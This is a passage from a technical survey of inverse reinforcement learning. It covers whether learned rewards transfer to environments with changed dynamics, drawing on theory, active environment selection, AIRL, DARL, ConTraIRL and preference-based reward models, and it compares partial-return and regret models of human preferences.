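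Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed a similar case with two states and two environments. The environments pass the rank test, but the true reward with its sign reversed still fits one expert perfectly and the other almost perfectly. This reversed reward leads to poor behaviour in a third environment.

They replace the rank test with a measure of the angle between the sets of rewards that the two environments leave undetermined. In the machine example, each environment narrows the reward to a line in the plane of $w$ and $b$. The lines for the 20% and 90% machines cross at about 34°, and those for the 20% and 21% machines at 0.4°. In general, each environment leaves an $n$-dimensional subspace of rewards undetermined, and two such subspaces have $n$ principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest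 angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the first angle is always 0. The second, $\theta_2$, is 0 exactly when the rank test fails.

Suppose a learned reward makes both experts optimal to within $\hat\varepsilon$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a policy trained on this reward is optimal under the true one to within

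$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

under any dynamics on the same states and actions, where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the task. Each expert confines the learned reward to a narrow strip around one of the lines. Strips that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small diamond. Strips that are nearly parallel overlap in a long one, and a reward at its far end fits both experts while being badly wrong elsewhere. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times larger.

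With one expert, the guarantee covers only environments similar to the expert's own. The bound for a new environment $P$ is

$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\right\},$$

where $P_0$ is the expert's environment, $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle and $D$ is the largest distance between two rewards under consideration. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. When all the angles are small, the two environments leave nearly the same directions open, so an error that doesn't show in the first environment does little harm in the second. For the same reason, demonstrations in the second would add almost nothing about how to behave in a third. (The earlier theorem about a change of one percentage point still stands: it allows rewards of any size that depend on the next state, whereas here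 their size is limited and they depend only on the state and action.)

The constants make both guarantees weak in practice. With the usual entropy term, the bound for two experts contains the factor $\exp\big(2R/(\lambda(1-\gamma))\big)$, where $R$ is the largest reward. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = \lambda$, that is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. In a small gridworld test, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two experts, one exposed to a north wind and the other to an east wind, with between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. As the winds grew stronger and the second angle widened, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with shifted controls, as the geometry predicted.

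### Choosing where to watch the expert

If demonstrations are hard to collect, it matters which environments the expert gives them in. Villin and colleagues assume a fixed list of environments, a limit of $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations in one environment per round, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. During a warm-up, the expert demonstrates the task in each environment in turn, because there isn't yet enough data to tell which environments are informative.
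2. The algorithm estimates the reward from all demonstrations so far. It looks for the weights under which the best policies would outscore the expert by as little as possible, and disregards the components that a given environment can't reveal.
3. For each environment $P$, it computes a matrix $H_P$ that measures how strongly the optimal policy there would react to a small change in each direction of the reward. If a change would not affect the expert's behaviour, demonstrations in $P$ contain no information about it.
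4. It adds up these matrices over the rounds so far to get $H_k$, and computes the information gain $g_k(P) = \lVert H_k^{-1/2} H_P H_k^{-1/2} \rVert$. The gain is large if $P$ would reveal much about a direction that the existing data barely cover. The expert next demonstrates the task in the environment with the largest gain, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

After the warm-up, the loss from using the learned reward in environment $P$ is at most about $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. The environment where there is most left to learn is therefore also the one where the current reward could cause the largest loss, and a demonstration there reduces both the amount left to learn and the possible loss.

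By the end, the worst loss over the listed environments is at most of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, whereas a learner that keeps cycling through a hundred environments, only one of them informative, uses 99% of its rounds on the others. For environments outside the list, the bound has a second term, a bias from the directions of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this bias, which shrinks only if the list is changed to reveal more of those directions.

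Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They built four kinds of training set, each with ten environments: equivalent ones, between which rewards transfer perfectly; similar ones; uniformly diverse ones, between which transfer is equally weak for every pair; and arbitrarily diverse ones, where some pairs are much closer than others. In the equivalent sets every method did about equally well, including simple copying of the expert. The differences were largest in the arbitrarily diverse sets. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers also measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that no method had seen (multiplied by 100 here):

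| Method | Trained on uniformly diverse set | Trained on arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

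The last two rows bear on the old argument that rewards transfer better than policies. A reward learned in a single environment did worse in new ones than a policy copied from a single environment. Learning a reward helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments. In the uniformly diverse sets of environments, visiting each in turn achieved nearly all of the gain.

The angle between pairs of environments is also an imperfect predictor of transfer in these results. Rewards learned from the uniformly diverse sets, whose average second angle was only about 2°, transferred much better than rewards learned from the arbitrarily diverse sets, where it was 33°. A wide angle between two environments is sufficient for broad transfer, but ten environments can jointly cover directions that no pair of them covers.

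The main result, that the active method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations, comes from a set of 100 small mazes with three possible goals. The method did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The guarantee doesn't cover the version that achieved this, which had no warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable squares carries a special reward.

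### Adding comparisons to demonstrations

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, approach the problem from the teacher's side. Their teacher already knows the true reward and looks for the smallest set of environments and feedback that would convey it. The feedback can be demonstrations, comparisons of two trajectories, corrections of an agent's attempt, or emergency stops. With a teacher who never errs, each reduces to statements that one trajectory is at least as good as another:

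$$w^{\top}\big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $w$ now stands for the reward's weights and $\Phi(\xi)$ adds up the discounted features along trajectory $\xi$. The method lists every such constraint that the training environments could produce. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints until the list is complete, and afterwards chooses individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

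Larian and colleagues tried this on 50 layouts of a 6×6 grid and 50 layouts of a world with lava, holding out ten of each. Average regret on the held-out layouts was zero in the grid with every type of feedback, and close to zero in the lava world. Random feedback with the same number of queries left some regret in every case. The gain came mostly from which environments and which feedback the teacher chose, rather than from the number of environments. With demonstrations in the grid, the method used 4.3 environments on average, while random teaching used 5.2.

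One demonstration implies that the expert's choice beats every alternative at each state along the way, and with five queries demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards more than any other type of feedback. But demonstrations never rank two bad options. An expert who always keeps well away from lava doesn't show whether touching it once is worse than walking beside it for a long time, while a comparison of those two paths does. With unlimited data, comparisons therefore determine strictly more about the reward. In the experiments, comparisons needed 15 to 20 queries to come close to demonstrations, and in the lava world random comparisons were often uninformative because the two paths rarely differed in contact with lava.

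Combining demonstrations with comparisons also gave regret near zero, but well-chosen demonstrations alone had already achieved that, so the experiments could show little added benefit from comparisons. A teacher who knows the true weights could also provide them directly. The results are best read as an upper limit on what well-chosen feedback can achieve.

### What the guarantees take for granted

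The guarantees for several experts require that the experts share the same reward and that the dynamics are known. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank. For example, two identical factories would pass the test if the estimates of their success rates had small, different errors.

Assuming a linear reward with known features is harmless in the experiments by Villin and colleagues, because every combination of state and action has its own feature. This leaves 100 unknown weights in the random environments and 245 in the mazes. Larian and colleagues need only four weights in the lava world because they chose the features by hand, such as the distance to the goal and contact with lava. If hand-chosen features omit something the expert cares about, no choice of environments will recover it.

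The expert's randomness is hard to know, and misjudging it can lead to wrong decisions if the error differs between environments. If the factory expert is twice as random as we assume on both kinds of machine, we infer $w = 5$ and $b = 1$, which have the right proportions and lead to the same decisions. But if the expert is twice as random only on the new machines, which are unfamiliar, the log-odds there are −1.45, and we infer $w \approx 7.7$ and $b \approx 0.76$. Consider a third kind of machine, on which a diagnosis is 15 percentage points more likely to work than a patch. Under the true reward, patching is better, because the diagnosis gains 1.35 and forgoes a bonus of 2. Under the inferred reward, the diagnosis gains 1.04 and forgoes only 0.76, so the agent diagnoses.

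With two equations and two unknowns, this problem could not be detected. Demonstrations on the third machine would reveal it, because the inferred reward predicts that the expert diagnoses 57% of the time, while the true figure is 34%. An environment beyond the minimum therefore helps check the assumptions.

Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds when the reward or level of randomness is moderately wrong, but with an added error that more demonstrations can't remove. The guarantee doesn't cover experts who never vary their choices. For those experts, the two factories give only a range, from −0.9 to 5.4, and only if we already know that a running machine is worth 10.

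The method also takes a lot of computation, because each new estimate requires finding an optimal policy for every environment under consideration. The largest environment in the experiments had 49 states.

Actively choosing environments is worthwhile when they are easy to change and demonstrations are hard to get. A robotics laboratory can alter the weight or friction of an object in minutes but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. A company that wants to learn from its best salespeople can't change how customers react, so it has to use the regions and seasons it already has. The remaining bias depends on how much those differ.

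## Experiments that reuse a learned reward in a changed simulator

The theorems show that a learned reward can fit the data perfectly and still fail when the environment changes, but they don't show how often real algorithms learn such rewards. Simulators are convenient for measuring this because researchers know the true reward and can change the physics. The standard test has five steps.

1. Researchers train an expert on the true reward and record its behaviour.
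2. An algorithm that has no access to the true reward infers one from the recordings.
3. The researchers freeze the learned reward and change the simulator, for example by moving a wall or disabling a leg.
4. They train a new policy from scratch in the changed simulator, using only the frozen reward.
5. They measure the new policy's return under the true reward.

Two comparisons make the result interpretable. A policy trained on the true reward in the changed simulator gives a practical upper limit on the score. The old policy, copied over unchanged, gives the score that a policy trained on the learned reward has to beat.

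### Separating the reward from the shaping

The best-known algorithm tested this way is adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues built on an earlier imitation method called GAIL. GAIL trains a neural network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while training the agent to make its steps indistinguishable from the expert's. Once the agent fully succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step, so it can't provide a useful reward in another environment.

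AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The agent's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is known, so the discriminator only has to learn $f$, which consists of a reward term $g$ and a potential-shaping term made from $h$. Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to classify steps as the expert's or the agent's and training the agent on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi$. When the agent matches the expert, $D$ is ½ everywhere, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For an expert with an entropy bonus, this logarithm is the advantage.

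An advantage works well as a reward in the original environment but often badly in other environments. Suppose a goal at the end of a corridor is worth 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$. If we ignore the entropy bonus, the square two steps from the goal has a value of 8.1, the square in front of it 9, and the square behind it 7.29. Stepping forward has an advantage of $0.9 \times 9 - 8.1 = 0$, and stepping back has an advantage of $0.9 \times 7.29 - 8.1 \approx -1.54$. Now suppose a wall blocks the corridor just ahead, and the only route to the goal leads back and around. An agent trained on the old advantages as fixed scores for actions keeps pushing against the wall, because pushing forward still scores 0 and stepping back scores $-1.54$.

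$h$ is meant to absorb these differences in value. Fu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, an optimal discriminator has $g$ equal to the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equal to the value function plus a constant. They then keep $g$ and discard $h$. In the corridor, $g$ is 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere (up to the constant), so the agent goes around. If $g$ could also depend on the action, $g$ could equal the advantage and $h$ could be zero, so AIRL uses a state-only reward when the reward has to transfer.

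### The decomposability condition

In some environments, even a state-only $g$ can get mixed up with $h$. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

Suppose two pairs of functions have the same sum on every possible transition, $a(s) + b(s') = c(s) + d(s')$. Rearranging gives $a(s) - c(s) = d(s') - b(s')$. The left side doesn't depend on $s'$, so the right side must have the same value for all states that can follow $s$. If every state is linked to every other, that value is the same for all states, and the two pairs differ only by a constant.

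A factory that strictly alternates between day and night states violates the condition, because no state can lead to both a day state and a night state at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can add 9 to the reward of every day state and subtract 10 from the reward of every night state. The changes cancel over each day and the night that follows, since $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, so the expert behaves as before. But in a new factory where the agent can prolong the day, it would collect the extra 9 at every step of that day. Letting the original factory sometimes stay in the same state for another step would link day to night and remove the problem.

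The learned reward matches the true reward up to a constant, and leads to the best policies under any dynamics, if three conditions hold: the dynamics are decomposable, the true reward depends only on the state, and the algorithm finds a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, which led to an optimal policy under new transition probabilities. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on it under the new probabilities did only slightly better than random actions.

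In the maze test, the agent had to reach a goal behind a wall. The way around was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. AIRL with a state-only reward was the only method that consistently reached the goal in the changed maze. The policy copied from GAIL scored −29.9, and an earlier adversarial IRL method scored about −40 to −42, whether or not its reward included actions. Rewards that included actions encouraged the agent to follow the old route into the wall.

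The other test changed the agent's body. The expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, while the copied policy scored −58.8 and didn't move forward.

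This is good evidence that the reward captured something about the goal that the policy did not. It is also consistent with Villin and colleagues' finding that rewards learned in one environment transferred poorly, because their rewards could depend on actions. However, on the disabled ant, the agent trained on the learned reward scored about 41% of the 315.5 reached by an agent trained on the true reward. The experiment doesn't show whether this gap arose because the learned reward was wrong or because it was harder to learn from.

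### What a state-only reward cannot express

The bonus for patching a broken machine depends on the action, because it represents the time a patch saves. Suppose patches hold 75% of the time on a new machine and diagnoses work 80% of the time. Under the true reward, patching is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 0.75 \times 10 = 8.75$ and diagnosing is worth 7.2, so the agent should patch. With a reward that depends only on whether the machine is running, the values are 6.75 and 7.2, so the agent diagnoses instead. Such a reward also omits penalties for using energy, which depend on the action too.

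Fu and colleagues also measured how well AIRL imitates an expert when nothing changes. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the version whose reward could depend on actions scored 1839.8, the state-only version scored 891.9, and the expert scored 1811.2. The two versions scored much closer together on the ant (1238.6 against 1089.3) and nearly the same on a swimming robot (139.1 against 136.4).

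Adding the last action to the state lets a state-only reward depend on that action, but it also brings back the old ambiguity. In the earlier example where two actions swap destinations, the expert reaches X only by taking $a$. A reward for "in X, having taken $a$" fits the data, which don't determine the reward for "in X, having taken $b$".

### Hiding the dynamics from the reward

A different approach is to let the reward depend on actions but keep it from using information about where they lead. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, call their method DARL. One network encodes the state and another encodes the action, and the discriminator sees only the combined code $z$. The encoders minimise

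$$\text{classification loss} + \eta\, I(z; s'),$$

where $I(z;s')$ is the mutual information between the code and the next state, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It can't be computed directly, so DARL trains a further network to predict the next state from $z$. The encoders then learn to make that network's prediction no better for the real next state than for one taken at random from other data.

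DARL also addresses a problem unrelated to dynamics. As the agent improves, the discriminator is trained on fewer beginner's mistakes and loses its ability to recognise them. Luo and colleagues found that the final GAIL discriminator on the half-cheetah gave bad behaviour higher rewards than good behaviour. A new policy starts from scratch, so such a reward misleads it from the beginning. DARL saves a copy of the discriminator every five iterations over a 500-iteration run and averages the rewards from all the copies.

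For the transfer test, Luo and colleagues drew 20 gravity values between 5.3 and 18 m/s² and picked one at random for each trajectory. Their main measure, reward consistency, is the share of policy updates in which the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction. An uninformative reward would score around 0.5.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
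| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The true returns of policies trained on DARL's reward stayed close to those of policies trained on the true reward. The consistency scores are a little harder to interpret because each reward was scored on the sequence of policies it produced, so the comparisons differed between methods.

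The most informative result comes from varying $\eta$ on the half-cheetah. With $\eta = 0$, which leaves the dynamics unhidden, the agent still learned in the original simulator but learned nothing under changed gravity. This separates the effect of hiding the dynamics from the effect of averaging many discriminators. A large $\eta$ also hurt performance because it removed information that the reward needed. For example, a runner's current speed matters to the reward but also predicts its next position. The right $\eta$ may therefore be hard to choose without testing in the changed environment.

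### Wind on the lander

In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) mainly aim to make reward learning stable. Their algorithm, PIRO, limits how far the reward can move in each update. In an idealised version where the agent computes the best policy exactly, every update makes the expert's behaviour more probable. They note that action-values mix the reward with the dynamics, so PIRO learns an explicit reward instead.

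The PIRO paper tests transfer in LunarLander, a simple game in which a craft has to land on a pad. It learns a reward in the original game, then adds random wind and trains a new policy on that reward. The paper describes the new policy as generally robust, with some failures, but its only evidence is pictures of landings. It reports no scores and doesn't compare the new policy with a copied policy or one trained on the true reward, so we can't tell whether the learned reward helped or whether the old policy would have coped with the wind anyway. PIRO's strong scores elsewhere, such as 5967 on the ant task against the expert's 5926, come from unchanged simulators, so they measure imitation rather than transfer.

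### Dynamics and goals in new combinations

In practice the goal may change along with the dynamics. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) study combinations of a body and a goal that each appear in the demonstrations, but never together. Their half-cheetah has only its front leg working, only its back leg, or both, and it has to walk or run, forwards or backwards, which makes 12 combinations. Nine came with full expert recordings, and the other three served as targets.

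ConTraIRL trains one encoder for dynamics and another for goals. The dynamics encoder learns to give similar codes to expert states that share the same working legs and the same phase of the task (such as standing, walking or running) even if their goals differ. The goal encoder does the same with the roles exchanged. The reward for a state is

$$\hat r(s,d,g,\psi) = \Phi_d(s,d)^{\top} z_d(\psi) + \Phi_g(s,g)^{\top} z_g(\psi),$$

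where $\Phi_d$ and $\Phi_g$ are now the codes for dynamics $d$ and goal $g$, and $z_d(\psi)$ and $z_g(\psi)$ are the experts' average codes in phase $\psi$. An agent with a new combination thus earns reward for resembling experts with the same body and experts with the same goal.

Policies trained this way achieved 93% to 97% of the expert's return on the target combinations for four simulated robots, compared with 89% to 92% for the best competing method on each robot. Replacing the two encoders with one reduced the result from 95% to 59% on the half-cheetah and from 93% to 27% on the ant. In harder tasks, where a robot arm feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch while avoiding a pillar, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for the best competing method.

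These numbers come from a much easier test than the one Fu and colleagues used. The reward isn't frozen. It trains together with policies in the target environments, and it also has access to some expert states from there. By default these are a random 20% of the states in one expert trajectory. On the half-cheetah, the results depend heavily on them:

| Share of the target trajectory's states available | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
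|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL, share of expert return | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Best rival method | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The reward was nearly useless without target states, a case Gui and colleagues place outside the scope of their work. The method also needs a phase label for every state. The codes are not fully separated, since a small classifier could guess the goal from the dynamics code 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. I think the experiments show that separate encoders make good use of a few target examples, but not that the learned reward transfers without them.

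### High accuracy and bad policies

In theory, comparisons looked better than demonstrations because enough of them would determine the reward of every possible transition. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested a large but finite number in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated 52,326 comparisons from the true rewards of three simulated robot tasks, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a policy on it in the same simulator.

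| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward gave the unsuccessful policy trained on it a higher score than the successful policy (277 against 124 in the feeding task), so the failures came from the reward rather than from the policy training.

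In the feeding task, for example, nearly all recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in centimeters in front of the mouth, negative if the spoon is behind it. The rewards $-|d|$ and $-d$ are equal at every spoon position in front of the face, so comparisons of those positions can't distinguish them. But at 20 cm behind the mouth, the first reward is −20 and the second is +20, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. The robot learned to move the spoon toward and even behind the person's head.

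Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the model relies on features that correlate with the reward in the data but don't cause it. In the reaching task, the true reward doesn't use joint angles or speeds, and removing them from the model's input greatly improved the policy. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only slightly. This accuracy generally predicted policy quality poorly, and some models with over 99% accuracy still failed.

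The simulator stayed the same in these experiments, and the new policy alone took the robot to states that the comparisons had barely covered, as in the low-error, high-regret examples. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons from the old environment is therefore weak evidence that the model will work in a new one.

### Asking about the target environment

Asking people about the situations that will matter helps if coverage is the problem. Active learning methods choose questions using an acquisition function, which scores each possible question by how useful the answer would be. The usual function measures how much information the answer is expected to give about the reward's parameters. In 2024, Ellis and colleagues proposed a more general function that scores a question by how much it helps the learned reward agree with the true one on whatever the developer cares about, such as the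 ranking of behaviours in another domain.

On the new machines in the example, where patches hold 90% of the time, patching is the better choice for any bonus above −0.9. Once the developer knows that the bonus is positive, asking whether it is 2 or 5 would reveal more about the parameters but couldn't change any decision on those machines, so the developer should ask about something else. Choosing questions this way requires some idea of the target domain in advance. Ellis and colleagues found that it outperformed the usual criterion in their assistive-robot experiment with a change of domain.

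### Should a reward model know the dynamics?

REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), which Metcalf and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the opposite approach to DARL. It trains the reward model on people's comparisons and also trains it to predict an encoded version of the next state from the current state and action. This prediction task needs no human labels and gives the model a useful representation of the environment before it has seen many comparisons, so learning a good policy takes fewer human judgements.

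DARL removes information about the next state because it hurts transfer, while REED adds it because it helps learning. Both could be right, since Metcalf and colleagues designed REED to learn efficiently in a given environment. The result with $\eta = 0$ suggests that adding this information could make transfer worse, but that result comes from demonstrations, and its model was free to pick up the dynamics rather than trained to do so.

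Learning the reward from comparisons rather than demonstrations may also reduce the harm. A demonstration can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, so a model that knows the dynamics can easily learn to reward actions for where they led under the old dynamics. Comparisons of short clips penalise this, because shaping changes a clip's total reward depending on its start and end states. It is unclear how far that protection extends to states outside the data. The direct test would be to train two preference models, one with the prediction task and one without, freeze both, and train new policies on them under changed gravity. REED's main experiments didn't do this, and the question seems open.

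### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

Testing a learned reward by retraining a policy takes a lot of computation, and a poor result, such as the disabled ant's 41%, could be due to either the reward or the policy's training. When the true reward is known, researchers can instead measure how much the learned reward differs from it.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, ignores shaping and scale, as STARC does. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

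$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If we add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the terms in $\Phi$ cancel, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent up to shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposite ones. Tien and colleagues used it to analyse their misidentified rewards.

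Because EPIC draws states independently, its averages include transitions that could never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. The learned reward has never seen such transitions, so its values there are arbitrary and can distort the distance. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, draws the next states from a model of the environment instead:

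$$C_P(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S'') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows $s$ and $S''$ follows $s'$ under the dynamics $P$. The shaping terms still cancel, and the averages stay much closer to transitions that can actually occur.

When the dynamics change, the answer can depend on which transitions are chosen. In the swap example, one reward gives 1 for choosing $a$ and another gives 1 for reaching X, and both give 0 afterwards.

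| Transitions used for the comparison | Reward for $a$ | Reward for X | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old dynamics: $a$ to X, $b$ to Y | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| New dynamics: $a$ to Y, $b$ to X | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| All four, equally often | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.71 |

The two rewards are identical when compared on the old transitions but opposite when compared on the new ones. A developer who wants to know whether a reward will transfer should therefore compare rewards on transitions from the new environment, which a simulator can generate before anyone trains a policy there.

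Outside a simulator, the true reward is usually unknown, but a developer can still compare learned rewards with each other. If two reward models fit the same data equally well but score transitions from the new environment very differently, at least one of them is wrong about those transitions, and the developer knows to ask people about them next.

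## Whether human preferences measure reward or the quality of decisions

Asking people about the new environment helps only if the algorithm interprets their answers correctly. The results about comparisons so far have assumed that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to choose the clip with the larger total. Suppose a rater sees two clips of the broken factory machine, both ending right after the expert acts. In one, the expert patches the fault and gets a reward of 2, and in the other, the expert diagnoses it and gets 0. A rater who adds up rewards prefers the patch, but one who knows the machines may well prefer the diagnosis because it was the better decision.

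### Two models of a choice

The usual assumption is the partial-return model. For two clips $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$,

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\xi_1} r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\xi_2} r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best decisions. They call this the clip's regret:

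$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{\xi} A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi_2) - \text{regret}(\xi_1)\big).$$

Regret here means the loss from the decisions in one clip, whereas earlier it meant the loss from a whole policy. In the machine example, the partial-return model predicts that raters choose the patch 88% of the time. Under the best policy, the advantage is −3.4 for patching and 0 for diagnosing, so the regret model predicts that raters choose the diagnosis 97% of the time.

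When actions have certain results and there is no discounting, the values in the middle of a clip cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\xi} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

Unlike the partial-return model, the regret model depends on where a clip starts and ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has received no penalty. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped, which carries a small penalty. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

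Partial return and regret also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has one chance in a thousand of paying 1,000, so buying it loses 1 on average. A clip in which the ticket wins has a partial return of 998 but a regret of 1, while a clip in which nobody buys a ticket scores 0 on both. A third model, change in expected return, applies the start-and-end formula even when results are uncertain. A lucky win raises this score, as it does partial return, but the score also includes the value of the final state.

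### What regret comparisons can identify

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons made by regret determine which policies are optimal, even if raters never err and nobody knows the discount factor. Comparisons made by partial return don't guarantee this. For example, suppose one gamble yields a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability, another yields 9 or −10 with equal probability, and abstaining yields 0. Only the first gamble is worth taking, but an error-free rater who goes by partial return ranks winning above abstaining and abstaining above losing in both cases, so the rankings can't distinguish the two gambles. A rater who goes by regret prefers any clip of the first gamble to abstaining, even one that loses, and prefers abstaining to any clip of the second.

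This guarantee covers the optimal policies in the environment that the raters saw, but not the reward itself. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution change the reward but leave every $A^*$ unchanged, so neither regret comparisons nor demonstrations can detect them. The theoretical result that enough comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition holds for raters who judge by partial return. If people judge by regret, their comparisons are more useful to a developer who trains and uses the agent in one environment, and less useful to one who wants to reuse the reward in another.

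### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues built a game to test which model better fits human preferences. In the game, a van crosses a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of +50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1.

The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $5 each. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts, drove the van on practice maps, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers discarded the data of 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and of 35 more who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

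| Model of the choices | Average prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

A loss of 0.620 means the model gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 54%, and a loss of 0.573 means roughly 56%. The regret model predicts better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. The regret model weights the start value, partial return and end value at −1, 1 and 1, and the partial-return model weights them at 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights in the last row, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to the money it made on the way, but they corrected for where it started only about half as much as the regret model does.

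Knox and colleagues then learned a reward from the choices under each model, computed the best policy for that reward, and scored the policy on the true reward, with 0 for random driving and 1 for the best possible policy. Learning a reward is harder under the regret model because each candidate reward implies different optimal values. To approximate these values, they prepared 70 policies in advance and recorded how much of each reward feature every policy would accumulate from each state. A policy's value under any candidate set of weights is then the weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value among the 70 policies approximates the optimal value.

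With 181 or more comparisons, both models always led to scores above 0.9, though the regret model's scores were almost always slightly higher. With 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model reached 0.9 more often.

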